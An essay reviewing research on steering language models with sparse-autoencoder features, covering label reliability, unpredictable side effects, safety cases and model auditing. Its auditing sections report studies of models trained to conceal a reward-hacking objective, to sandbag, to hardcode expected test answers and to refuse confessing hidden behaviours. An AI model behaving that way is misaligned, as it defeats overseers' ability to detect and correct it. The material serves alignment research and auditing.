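If a feature's label describes something in the model, a second SAE trained on the same activations should learn that feature too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched each feature with a counterpart and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder vectors. By this measure, 42 per cent of features were shared in Pythia 160M and 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs had a larger dictionary.

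Features without a counterpart in the other SAE could still have convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a model using that description predicted its activations with a score of 0.865. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features that model uses.

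Gerasimov and colleagues report less pessimistic results. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and compared only the decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in almost none. In dictionaries of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 2B, 56 to 68 per cent of features were stable by this standard, depending on the layer, and at most 4 per cent almost never reappeared. The studies used different dictionaries, parts of the network and matching rules, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

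The unstable features also mattered less to the SAE's reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions. Removing them did little harm, while removing far fewer stable features did much more. The unstable features' labels tended to describe spelling and punctuation, and GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88 per cent accuracy from the labels alone. As a group, the unstable features covered similar regions of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided those regions differently. The model may have real structure in those regions but no single correct set of directions to label.

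A similarity of 0.7 is also a loose standard for steering, because it allows the two directions to be about 45 degrees apart. Suppose a developer replaced a feature with a counterpart whose similarity to it was 0.7, and added 400 units. The edit would move the activation 280 units along the original direction and about 286 at right angles to it, even though both features might deserve the same label as detectors.

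This weakens the inference from a direction's label to how the model works, but it doesn't change what a particular edit does, since the developer steers with one fixed direction from one file. It is uncertain whether feature 11898 would reappear if its SAE were retrained. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so agreement between Gemma Scope dictionaries is weak evidence of stability. Gerasimov and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 2B come from a different type of SAE, so they may not apply to this feature.

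A label's reliability can also depend on the training data. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a refusal feature that researchers found using chat-formatted text but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text. They argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. By that standard, developers relying on a label should at least retrain the SAE, look for the feature again, and steer with any counterpart they find.

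### Improving the labels

These problems come partly from how people write labels, and researchers have found ways to write better ones. Output features, which Arad and colleagues found better for steering, are easier to describe by what they cause. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation, though the texts that activate it have no simple description.

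*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) turns this idea into a method. It describes a feature by the tokens that become more likely when a researcher amplifies it, or by the tokens that score highest when its direction is passed through the output matrix. These descriptions captured the effects of steering better than descriptions based on activating texts. Combining the two kinds of description worked best for predicting both when a feature fires and what it does.

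In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a language model to label features. The model proposes several labels for a feature, another model writes texts to fit each one, and the researchers measure how strongly those texts activate the feature in the target model. They then train the labelling model to prefer labels whose texts activate the feature strongly over labels that merely sound plausible. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the standard label was about coding and web development, and a text written to fit it did not activate the feature at all. The new label was about the Dart programming language, and its text activated the feature strongly.

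At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the new labels scored 72 per cent for describing features' effects on output, compared with 57 per cent for the standard labels. At one layer of Gemma 2 27B, the score rose only from 33 to 38 per cent, slightly below that of labels written by GPT-5 and Claude. The training rewards labels that predict when a feature fires, so any improvement in predicting its effects is indirect. A developer who cares about steering could instead have the labeller predict how an edit will change the model's answers, run the edit, and reward accurate predictions.

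Better labelling may not favour sparse features for long, though. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert a feature's direction into a language model and fine-tune the later layers to describe it. The trained model can label features it has never seen, including features from separately trained dictionaries, without needing texts that activate them. Their results are for SAE features, but the input is a direction, so a developer could try the same approach on a mean-difference vector. If it worked, the dense edit would also have a label, which would need the same tests as a sparse feature's label.

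For feature 11898, a label that included the existing test results might read: "More active on names Gemma 2 2B has no facts about. Adding 400 units at the name and through the end of the prompt raised abstention on unknown entities from 33 to 79 per cent. Ordinary values at the name alone had little effect." A reviewer could learn much more from this than from "unknown entity". But everything after the label's first sentence comes from running the edited model, and a developer could write the same kind of description for a mean-difference vector.

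## Whether side effects can be predicted before steering

A reviewer who knows that adding feature 11898 makes Gemma 2 2B abstain more often still needs to know what else the edit changes. Premise 3 is that the reviewer can predict these side effects. Here, a side effect is predictable if someone can forecast it from the edit's description before running the steered model.

A small side effect can still be unforeseen if nothing in the edit's record indicated that it would occur. Measuring a side effect after steering, as researchers did when they counted the word errors added in Whisper, is also different from predicting it.

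### Surprises from steering in 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic reported steering Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics. It ran every evaluation on every feature, including those that seemed to have little to do with the feature's label. The model's general knowledge held up for all 29 features at steering factors between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range.

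Within the range, some labels correctly suggested what steering would do. Raising a feature labelled as a pro-life stance increased anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent, and raising one labelled as left-wing ideology reduced them by 47 per cent. Other labels were misleading. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased the model's gender-bias score by 10 per cent, although a reviewer might expect awareness of bias to lower it. It also increased the age-bias score by 13 per cent. The pro-life feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while the feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9 per cent. A reviewer who chose tests by label would probably have missed the pro-life feature's effect on immigration answers.

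These scores were noisy because the researchers estimated accuracy from ten samples per question. In a limited comparison, they also found that changing the prompt had off-target effects comparable to those of steering. Poor predictability may therefore be a general problem with changing a model's behaviour, not one specific to SAE features.

A month later, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues reported much larger side effects in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They looked for features that were active while Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They clamped the feature that most consistently increased refusals and tested the model on harmful and safe requests, general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

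| Phi-3 Mini | Harmful requests refused (%) | Safe requests refused (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Refusal feature clamped to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Refusal feature clamped to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

A reviewer could have guessed from the label "refusal" that the steered model would refuse more safe requests, but not that it would fail more than half of the mathematics problems it used to solve. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model was answering the questions incorrectly. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than any other option.

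O'Brien and colleagues then steered with a feature related to philosophy, to see whether the damage was limited to refusal steering. Some of the losses were even larger, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. An edit with no obvious connection to truthfulness can therefore cause hallucinations. Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards refusal also lowered its MMLU score, from 68 to 59 per cent. They compared SAE steering with prompting and with a method that redirects the model's attention, but not with a dense vector, so the damage may not be specific to sparse edits.

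Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) later found a gentler setting in *CorrSteer*. They set each feature's strength to its average activation on successful answers, which keeps the added amount close to the natural range. On Gemma 2 2B, their edit raised refusals of harmful requests from 46 to 60 per cent and lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.2 points, but it also raised refusals of safe requests from 2 to 22 per cent. At twice the strength, the model broke down and refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Cho and colleagues discovered both the small MMLU loss and the breakdown by running the steered model.

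### Forecasts learned from thousands of edits

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, used an SAE to measure what a steering vector does. They generated text with and without the vector, fed both sets of text back through Gemma 2 2B as far as layer 12, and recorded the feature activations there. The effect of the vector is the difference in averages:

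y = mean f(h) over steered text − mean f(h) over unsteered text

Each entry of y is the change in one of the SAE's 16,384 features. One feature fired on the names of months, but steering with it made the model write the digits of years. Chalnev and colleagues found that the feature fired only on months that followed a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next. The effect makes sense in hindsight, but a reviewer who read only the label "months" would have expected the model to write about months.

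The SAE also didn't make the whole effect interpretable. The largest change, more than three times the size of the next largest, was in a feature that fired on 45 per cent of tokens with no clear pattern.

Chalnev and colleagues then tried to predict these effects. They measured y for 50,000 steering vectors and fitted a linear formula:

ŷ = xM + b

Here x is a steering vector, ŷ is the forecast change in every feature, and M and b are a matrix and a vector learned from the 50,000 examples. A developer could calculate ŷ for a new vector before running the steered model. The formula also works with any direction, so a developer could apply it to a mean-difference vector and give a reviewer a list of the named features that vector should change. This weakens premise 5, that a dense vector cannot provide the same knowledge as a sparse one.

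The researchers tested the formula indirectly, by using it to design steering vectors. To raise feature j, they took its column M_j, which gives the direction with the largest predicted effect on that feature, and subtracted a correction for changes that steering tends to cause in general:

s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

They scored text on nine topics for whether it discussed the topic and whether it was coherent, and multiplied the two scores.

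| Steering vector | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 0.129 | 0.218 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.217 | 0.253 |
| Vector designed with the formula | 0.360 | 0.338 |

The designed vectors did best on average, although the mean-difference vector won on four of the nine topics on the larger model. This is weaker evidence that side effects can be predicted than it seems, because M_j does not depend on the predicted effects on other features. Chalnev and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of solving for a vector predicted to raise the target feature without changing the others. It averaged only 0.120 on the 2B model, slightly below the plain SAE feature. This vector should have worked well if the predictions were accurate, although solving for it can also magnify small errors in M.

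They suggest that M_j avoids side effects for another reason. They set the strength of each training vector so that every vector worsened the model's next-word predictions by the same amount. Directions that disturbed many features reached that amount at a low strength, so their measured effects were smaller and counted for less in M. The formula could therefore favour directions that disturb few features, even if it can't predict what the others would disturb.

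### Forecasts from a feature's geometry

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tests premise 3 more directly. Duan took 300 SAE features from each of four models (GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B), calculated statistics about each feature without steering, and tested whether those statistics could predict how cleanly the feature would steer.

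To measure the true effects, Duan added one unit of the feature's direction at the last token of short passages from Wikipedia. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some were random, and some barely activated it. For each passage i, let Δℓᵢ be the change in the model's scores for every possible next token, and let Δℓ_avg be the average of these changes. Stability is then

S = average over passages of |cos(Δℓᵢ, Δℓ_avg)|

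A value of 1 means the edit pushes the next-token scores along the same line in every passage, and a value near 0 means its effects in different passages are nearly unrelated.

The second measure, collateral spread, counts disturbances to other features. Let C be the average number of features at a later layer that change by more than 0.05, out of a fixed panel of features that are often active. Duan divides this by the average size of the change in the next-token scores:

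E = average over passages of ‖Δℓᵢ‖

collateral per effect = C / (E + ε)

The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. Without the division, a feature that did nothing at all would look perfectly clean.

One of the predictors is crowding, which measures how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours in the dictionary:

crowding = average of |cos(d_f, d_g)| over the K features g closest to f

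Duan motivates this with an approximation for small edits. Adding α times d_f changes a later feature j by about α times the dot product of d_f with the direction feature j is most sensitive to. If d_f is close to many other features' directions, adding it will probably change many later features too. Other predictors were the lengths of the steered feature's encoder and decoder vectors, how often it fires alongside other features, and its direct effect on next-token scores through the output matrix.

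Duan combined these statistics in a linear model and tested it on features it had not been fitted to. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of disturbed features was 0.56 in GPT-2-small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma and 0.63 in Llama. Predictions based only on how often a feature fires were close to useless, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.14. The model succeeds partly by predicting how strong an edit is. Directions in the Llama dictionary vary in length, so adding one unit of a longer direction is a bigger edit and disturbs more features. When Duan predicted collateral per effect instead, the correlation for Llama fell from 0.63 to 0.47.

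Duan then used the linear model to rank new features by how cleanly they should steer, and steered on fresh passages with those at the top ("clean") and bottom ("messy") of the ranking. Each group had 25 to 32 features.

| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral per effect, clean | Collateral per effect, messy | Clean group significantly better on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 | Both |
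| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 | Stability |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 | Collateral |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 | Collateral |

Among the larger models, the benefit was clearest in Llama, where the clean features disturbed about a quarter fewer other features. The two groups had nearly equal effects on the next-token scores, so the difference did not come from weaker edits. In GPT-2-small, the stability result was solid, but the collateral result was not significant under the stricter of Duan's two corrections for multiple tests.

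The benefit in Gemma was tiny. Collateral per effect was 4 per cent lower in the clean group, partly because those edits had slightly larger effects. Features picked at random scored 0.434, almost the same as the clean group's 0.433. The predictions helped to avoid the worst features, but a developer would have done about as well by choosing at random. This matters because much of the evidence on abstention also comes from Gemma.

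Stability was also low in both of the larger models, even for the clean features. A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, so an edit's effect in a typical passage was almost perpendicular to its average effect. A reviewer could predict very little about the next case from the average.

The best single predictor differed between models. For collateral, it was crowding in GPT-2-small and the direct effect on next-token scores in Pythia and Llama. In Gemma, the strongest relationship was between the length of the encoder vector and a version of stability that also penalises effects in opposite directions. When Duan replaced the Llama SAEs with versions four times as wide, the statistics still predicted side effects, but choosing features by them now improved stability instead of collateral. A developer would therefore have to refit the predictor for each model and dictionary,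 after first steering with a few hundred features.

The edits were also far weaker than those used to reduce hallucination. Duan added one unit, whereas the published edit with feature 11898 adds 400, and an approximation for small edits may not apply at that strength. Duan repeated the test in GPT-2-small with half a unit and two units. The advantage in stability held, but the advantage in collateral was no longer significant at two units.

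None of these predictors is a feature label, which is the most important point for the argument from auditability. Duan's method would give the same forecast if no feature in the dictionary had a label. The forecast is also only a ranking or a count. A reviewer could learn from it that an edit will disturb 12 later features instead of 15, but not whether those features have anything to do with arithmetic or medical advice.

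Feature labels could help predict which abilities an edit will harm. A reviewer could list the features whose directions overlap most with the edit and use their labels to choose what to test. Duan did not try this, so we don't know how often such a list would identify the abilities that suffer. A developer could make the same kind of list for a dense vector. Duan steered only with SAE features, so the results don't show that the side effects of sparse edits are easier to predict than those of dense ones.

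### Comparisons with dense steering

The closest comparison of side effects comes from Cho and colleagues, who steered Gemma 2 2B with SAE features and with mean-difference vectors. For each task, they took the answers that steering had changed and calculated the share that had become wrong:

side effect ratio = answers that became wrong / all answers that changed

The sparse edit in this table uses one feature per layer, chosen because its activation correlated with success on the task. BBQ tests for social bias, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

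| Task | Sparse: answers changed | Sparse: ratio | Dense: answers changed | Dense: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 879 | 0.21 | 701 | 0.27 |
| BBQ, unambiguous questions | 465 | 0.27 | 1,626 | 0.62 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.37 | 120 | 0.64 |

The sparse edit had the lower ratio on all eight benchmarks, but the two edits often differed greatly in strength. On BBQ, the dense edit changed more than three times as many answers, and it might have done less harm at a lower setting. On MMLU, where the two edits changed roughly similar numbers of answers, the gap between their ratios was much smaller.

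Sparsity doesn't fully explain the gap either. Cho and colleagues also tested an SAE method that chooses features by a different statistic, and its ratio on MMLU was 0.42, worse than the dense edit's. The ratio counts only mistakes on the task the edit was meant to improve, so an edit could score perfectly while making the model much worse at other tasks.

No study appears to compare the side effects of sparse and dense steering at equal strength. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) compares SAEs and other interpretability methods with steering vectors, but it measures whether the edit succeeds and whether the text stays coherent. In October 2026, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) still listed replacing its dense directions with SAE features as future work. Goyal and Daumé (2026) deliberately left SAEs out of *Steering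 Safely or Off a Cliff?* because earlier studies found that SAE features steered less well, could damage the model's abilities and often missed important concepts such as refusal.

Goyal and Daumé tested dense steering methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters, focusing on a form of hallucination in which the model ignores the text it has been given and answers from memory. Steering made the models follow the text more faithfully. It also passed the usual safety checks, largely preserving fluency, benchmark scores and the ability to answer from memory when there was no text. But when they added irrelevant or misleading text, the steered models were more likely to be misled by it.

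A reviewer might well have predicted this from the purpose of the edit, since a model that relies more on its context will also rely more on bad context. That reasoning doesn't require a feature label, so a reviewer can also apply it to a dense vector whose purpose is known.

Other side effects of dense hallucination steering are much harder to foresee. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five dense methods on three models and measured what they call entanglement:

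entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

The average covers every dataset outside the category the edit was meant to change. Squaring the differences stops gains on one dataset from cancelling losses on another. The same procedure for steering against contradicting a supplied text moved Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right. Llama also became more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests, even when the edit was applied only under certain conditions.

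This is strong evidence that the usual description of a dense edit does not reveal its side effects. It does not show that a named feature would reveal more. Siu and colleagues tested no SAE features, and Anthropic's feature for a pro-life stance also had an unexpected political effect.

Forecasts can also fail when developers fine-tune a model. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social stereotypes suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones, a difference that overall scores did not show. Developers who steer a chat model with features learned from its base version, as in the experiments with feature 11898, should therefore check side effects on the chat model itself.

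### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A model's response to steering can also change while it is writing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and academic subjects while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability and steered it with a feature for body positions. The model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake, started again, and gave a mostly correct explanation, although the steering was still active.

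Llama 3.3 70B recovered in this way in 3.8 per cent of 4,877 steered responses, and the four smaller models did so in fewer than 1 per cent. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. These figures count only open self-corrections, so they would be higher if they included quieter recoveries. The rate was highest at moderate steering strengths, because weaker steering gave the model little to correct and stronger steering made the text incoherent.

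The model also recovered when the steering direction did not come from an SAE, at a rate of 3.6 per cent with dense vectors built from Wikipedia text. Recovery depended on some of the model's other features, as the rate fell from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent when McKenzie and colleagues switched off 26 features associated with self-correction.

They did not steer models towards abstention, and a model may be less likely to treat "I don't know" as a mistake than to treat a sudden passage about body positions as one. But if a model does recover when steered towards abstention, it could begin by declining a question and then invent an answer. Duan's measures would miss this, because they cover only the next token after the edit.

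The prompt also affects recovery. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track when going off-topic raised Llama 3.3 70B's recovery rate from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. An operator could add a similar instruction to the system prompt after a reviewer had approved the edit, which would alter how well the edit works without changing its record.

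## What named features add to a safety case, and at what price

Feature labels have not proved a reliable guide to side effects, but a safety case combines many pieces of evidence, so a reviewer rarely has to depend on one. Premise 4 is that knowing what a steered feature represents strengthens a safety case. Premise 5 is that a dense vector cannot provide the same knowledge, and premise 6 is that this knowledge is worth the extra false answers.

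### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim that someone could dispute, such as "at most 5 per cent of this assistant's answers are false". Evidence is whatever the developer has measured or recorded that bears on the claim. The argument is the developer's explanation of why the evidence is enough. For example, a developer that tested the assistant on trivia but plans to use it for medical questions has to explain why the trivia results should carry over.

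*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports that the nuclear, aviation and autonomous-vehicle industries already use safety cases. It distinguishes a safety case, which assesses one system, from the safety frameworks that AI developers publish, which set out an organisation's policy for managing risk across its systems. A company could use a safety case to decide whether to deploy a model, and a regulator could use it to check compliance. Writing out the safety argument in full also makes its weak steps easier to find.

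OpenAI took up the idea in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could easily be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Both documents concern whole models and training runs, so an edit that reduces hallucination would be one component of a safety case, with its own smaller argument.

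The role of interpretability in a safety case is less settled. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot show that a model lacks a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one can behave the same during testing as a model without one. To support such claims, they propose adding internal evidence from linear probes, comparisons of a model before and after training, and activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to find out which ones affect the output. They cite probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of strategically deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. None of these methods requires steering with a named feature.

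Seth and Sankarapu also think behavioural tests are sufficient for many ordinary claims, including bounds on bias and robustness. They do not discuss edits that reduce hallucination, but a claim about the rate of false answers seems ordinary in their sense, because a tester can ask questions and count the false answers. If so, most of the safety case for such an edit would need no evidence from inside the model.

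They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check or if the evidence does not support the inference drawn from it. A public dictionary helps with reproduction, because anyone with a copy of Gemma 2 2B can look up feature 11898 and repeat the published experiments. A dense vector would allow the same if its developer released it. The inference is harder to support, because a label based on what activates a feature is not enough to support a claim about everything the edit changes.

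Checking a label also requires access to the model's weights and activations. Seth and Sankarapu report that outside evaluators working under current regulation do not have this access. Many of them would have to take a label in a safety case on trust.

### A short case for one edit

Suppose a library wants the chat version of Gemma 2 2B to answer visitors' questions about films, songs and athletes, and its developer steers the model with feature 11898. The developer's main claim is that the steered assistant is acceptably safe for this service. The developer argues that this follows if six smaller claims are true.

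| Claim | What the label "unknown entity" contributes | What the developer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The running system applies the edit in the record | Nothing | A comparison of the recorded vector, layer, tokens and strength with the running code |
| 2. The feature tracks whether the model has facts about a name | A hypothesis | Activations on new known and unknown names |
| 3. At most 5 per cent of answers are false | Nothing about the rate | A count of false answers to typical visitors' questions |
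| 4. The assistant still answers most of the questions it can answer correctly | A warning about obscure names that the model does know | A count of lost correct answers, with separate figures for common and rare names |
| 5. No other important ability gets much worse | Some ideas about where to look | Tests of safety refusals, arithmetic, other languages and long conversations |
| 6. Staff will notice a failure and can switch the edit off | Nothing | A monitor, a threshold for action and a rehearsal |

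The label is most relevant to claim 2, for which the published evidence is moderate, but the safety case hardly depends on that claim. The library can use the assistant if the tests for claims 3 to 5 go well, even if the feature detects something slightly different from unfamiliar names, but a correct label would not make up for poor results on those tests.

Claim 2 would matter more if the library wanted to add a subject that nobody had tested, such as painters. Ferrando and colleagues chose features that worked across four types of entity, which gives some reason to expect this feature to work on painters too. However, the installation and removal tests showed little sign that the model's ordinary abstention depends on the feature, so a reviewer should hesitate to extend the results based on the feature's label. Testing the steered model on a few hundred questions about painters would be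 more convincing.

Lee and colleagues say that for a feature to support this kind of reasoning, researchers would need a stable causal unit, predictable effects when they intervene on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. In their view, steering with SAE features does not yet meet this standard well enough for developers to rely on it for debugging. One difficulty is that several features can seem to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the cause.

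The label could be most valuable for claim 5, because behavioural tests often miss rare failures. If a failure never appears in n randomly chosen tests, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. Showing that a side effect occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 answers therefore takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. If the side effect would occur only in one subject, which makes up 1 per cent of the questions, the equivalent rate within that subject is 1 in 1,000, and about 3,000 tests there would be enough. A label that identified that subject would reduce the number of tests by 99 per cent.

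A feature's label could help identify which subjects to test, but it can point to the wrong ones. Anthropic's pro-life feature, for example, unexpectedly affected answers about immigration. The SAE features that contribute most to a dense vector could also help identify subjects to test, so this benefit is not exclusive to sparse steering.

Claim 6 requires staff to monitor the assistant's answers as well as the feature's value. Che and Li note, citing other research, that a suppressed behaviour can return while the edited features stay at their set values.

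### Auditing a model is a different task

Much of the evidence that SAEs help auditors comes from searches for hidden problems in a model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a search in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective related to reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the developers intended. Four teams that did not know the objective then looked for it, using methods that included SAEs, conversations with the model and analysis of its training data, and three of them found it.

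Seth and Sankarapu describe the result as a success for interpretability because the teams with interpretability tools did better than the remaining team. But they mention that the losing team had no access to the training data. The winners might therefore have found the objective from the data alone, and with only four teams, it is impossible to tell how much the SAEs contributed.

Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42 per cent. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to finding the objective. These results may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had used this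 task while developing the agent.

In one example from that work, the agent used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by testing the model's behaviour. A reviewer could likewise use an SAE to find hypotheses to test on any steered model, whether the edit was sparse or dense.

A larger comparison suggests that SAEs are often not the best source of leads. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours between them. One behaviour was inventing citations when a user asked for sources on AI safety. The researchers trained the models on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then trained them not to confess.

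The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in each set of runs the researchers gave it one extra tool. After 25,000 tokens of work it had to name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It audited each model 16 times with each tool.

The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts through the target model and listed the 50 strongest features at each token. Another language model then removed tokens whose features had no common theme, since these were probably noise.

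With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of audits. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without using any internal activations. With this tool, an auxiliary model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text outside the usual chat format. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of target model.

SAEs did help the agent find one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model trained on documents, the agent found it in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. Features related to AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy. Yet the text-completion tool succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the same model, and so did another tool that needed no internal access.

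In another case the SAE produced a good lead that the agent failed to follow. The target had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An expert might have done better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between useful evidence and successful audits may narrow as agents improve. Their models also acquired each behaviour through narrow training, which could make them easier to audit than a model whose problem developed more gradually.

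In *AuditBench*, one tool steered the target with a dense mean-difference vector built from honest and dishonest responses. Success fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent, partly because the steered models often produced false confessions of misalignment. "Honesty" accurately described the examples behind the vector, but not its effect on the models. A developer who names a dense vector after its examples can therefore be misled in the same way as one who relies on a feature's label.

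*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) provides less conclusive evidence about the value of SAEs. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. The study had ten specially trained models and a single team of auditors, and the researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. The results looked promising, but the researchers caution that success under these conditions is not strong evidence that SAEs would have helped the auditors win.

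None of these experiments tested whether a reviewer can understand a steering edit. They started with an unknown problem in a model, whereas the reviewer of an edit starts with a known direction and wants to learn its effects. SAEs can also be useful for auditing without steering. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses sparse features as fixed variables for comparing models. SAEs' good record in audits is therefore a reason to keep one available, but it has little bearing on which direction to add when steering.

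### Discovering with features and acting by other means

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the negative results for SAEs come mainly from tasks with a known concept, and that SAEs are especially useful when the concept is unknown. In steering and detection, the researcher chooses a concept in advance, such as sycophancy, and looks for a way to change or detect it. In discovery, the researcher does not yet know which concept to look for. For example, a researcher might ask what makes people click on news headlines and use an SAE to find candidates such as surprise.

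For detection, Peng and colleagues point to a study of 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features did not outperform classifiers trained on Gemma 2 9B's own activations, even when examples were scarce or some were mislabeled. They find this unsurprising, because an SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information about a token than the activation it came from.

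One of their examples of discovery is how a model writes rhyming verse. The first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and the second line would end in "rabbit". Researchers found that features for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active as soon as the first line was complete. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and they confirmed it by intervening on the model. It would have been hard to list every concept that might be active at that point and test each one.

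Flawed features also do less harm in discovery than in steering. Suppose a feature labelled "surprise" activates on only half of all surprising headlines. A researcher can still take the idea from the label, mark the headlines for surprise directly, and test whether surprising ones get more clicks, all without relying on the feature's activations. In steering, the developer keeps using the feature itself, so its flaws affect every answer.

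For hallucination, this argument supports dividing the work between two methods. The developer already knows that the model should abstain when it lacks the facts, and can use whichever method achieves that best. An SAE could help the developer find out which other subjects and abilities the edit will affect.

Peng and colleagues do not rule out steering with SAEs, and they cite Arad and colleagues' work as a sign that it is improving. They also acknowledge that some researchers could accept the distinction but care more about known concepts, which would make SAEs less deserving of attention. Their explanation of the steering results is incomplete. They attribute the success of prompting to models' training to follow instructions, but this does not explain why a mean-difference vector, which also works by editing activations, often beats an SAE feature. Poor feature selection probably accounts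 for some of that gap.

### A dense vector with SAE diagnostics

The strongest alternative to a labelled sparse edit is a dense vector that the developer tests on the model's behaviour and examines with an SAE. The developer would first choose the vector and its strength by counting false answers and lost correct answers. They would then encode the contrasting examples with the SAE and list the features whose average activations differ most, because encoding the finished vector can give a misleading list.

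The developer would then look for the features that change most between unsteered and steered answers to ordinary prompts, as Chalnev and colleagues did. Peng and colleagues describe researchers using SAEs in a similar way to compare versions of a model. In one such comparison, researchers found that the larger of two OLMo 2 models was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, which few people would have thought to test. If the features that changed in the library's assistant included one for legal advice, the developer could write legal questions and check the answers.

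An incorrect label has limited consequences when the developer is using features to search for side effects. If the "legal advice" feature turns out to respond to formal vocabulary, the developer has wasted one test. In a sparse edit, the same error can mean that the developer has steered the model with the wrong feature. The search will also miss a side effect if the dictionary has no feature for it, but the ordinary behavioural tests might still find it.

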